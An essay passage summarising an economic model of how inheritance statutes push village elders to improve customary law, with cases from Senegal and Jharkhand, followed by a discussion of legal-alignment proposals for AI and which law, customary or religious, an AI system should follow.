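Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 1 and that a widow values community life at 10 and the elders' verdict at 2, so staying is worth 12. If she left, she would have 5 outside the community and expect 6 from the court, minus a cost of 1 for suing, for a total of 10. She therefore stays. A new statute then raises what she expects from the court to 9, so leaving is now worth 13. The elders can keep her by improving their verdict from 2 to 3, which makes staying worth 13 too. Their verdict still gives her far less than the statute would, but she gains without suing.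 Other widows also gain if the elders apply the new rule to everyone.

Aldashev and colleagues call this a "magnet effect". It depends on how many people are close to leaving. If new trading opportunities help only the better-off, fewer of the remaining poor may be close to leaving, and the elders can move the custom closer to what they prefer. In the model, a statute can also make the custom worse for those who stay.

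A more radical statute helps those who have already gone to the courts, but it also draws more people out of the community, which makes membership less valuable for those who remain. A moderate reform can be best for the poor if this loss is large enough and they dislike the risk of going to an unpredictable court. Under other conditions, either a radical reform or no reform is better.

The paper illustrates the model with other researchers' fieldwork. In the Senegal valley, women gained more schooling and more work outside farming, so they depended less on their relatives. Families there have begun to compensate women for the land they do not inherit, though the custom still does not give daughters the half share that the Qur'an prescribes. In Jharkhand, India, a 1949 act protected a woman without brothers by letting her resident husband inherit her family's land as an adopted son-in-law.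 Village elders then changed their custom in women's favour, apparently because they wanted to look fair. The act seems to have been more effective because it was close to existing practice.

These cases fit the model, but they do not test it against other explanations. In *Eradicating Women-Hurting Customs*, Platteau, Camilotti and Auriol distinguish three ways a reform might work. A law can give people a focal point, so that each expects others to change their behaviour; it can strengthen someone's bargaining position; or a campaign about rights can change what people want. Aldashev and colleagues mainly model the second, in which the elders treat the widow better because she could go to court, even if nobody in the village thinks the statute deserves obedience.

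### Law as a standard for AI systems

Researchers who want AI systems to follow the law also have to say which rules deserve to be followed. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose designing systems to comply with the legal rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing. They prefer law to companies' own specifications on grounds of fair procedure, because democratic lawmaking is, ideally, transparent and publicly accountable.

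Some writers accept that some laws do not deserve obedience. They argue that a well-designed system would not comply with laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They leave less extreme cases open, such as tax laws that harm a politically weak minority, and warn that letting systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. They mention international human rights law as one possible standard.

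Kolt and colleagues suggest deciding whose law applies by where the system or its servers operate, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. These tests select a territory, which may contain several legal orders. Neither they nor Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, discuss customary or religious law. Caputo wants AI to respect plural values, but he describes law as general rules made by bodies with recognised lawmaking authority. Kolt and colleagues do mention private rules, noting that the original principles for Anthropic's Claude drew partly on Apple's terms of service.

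A system told to follow the law of Sierra Leone would have to take account of custom, because the constitution makes it part of that law. If a country's constitution doesn't mention custom, the system's designers would have to decide whether the brothers' rule counts as law.
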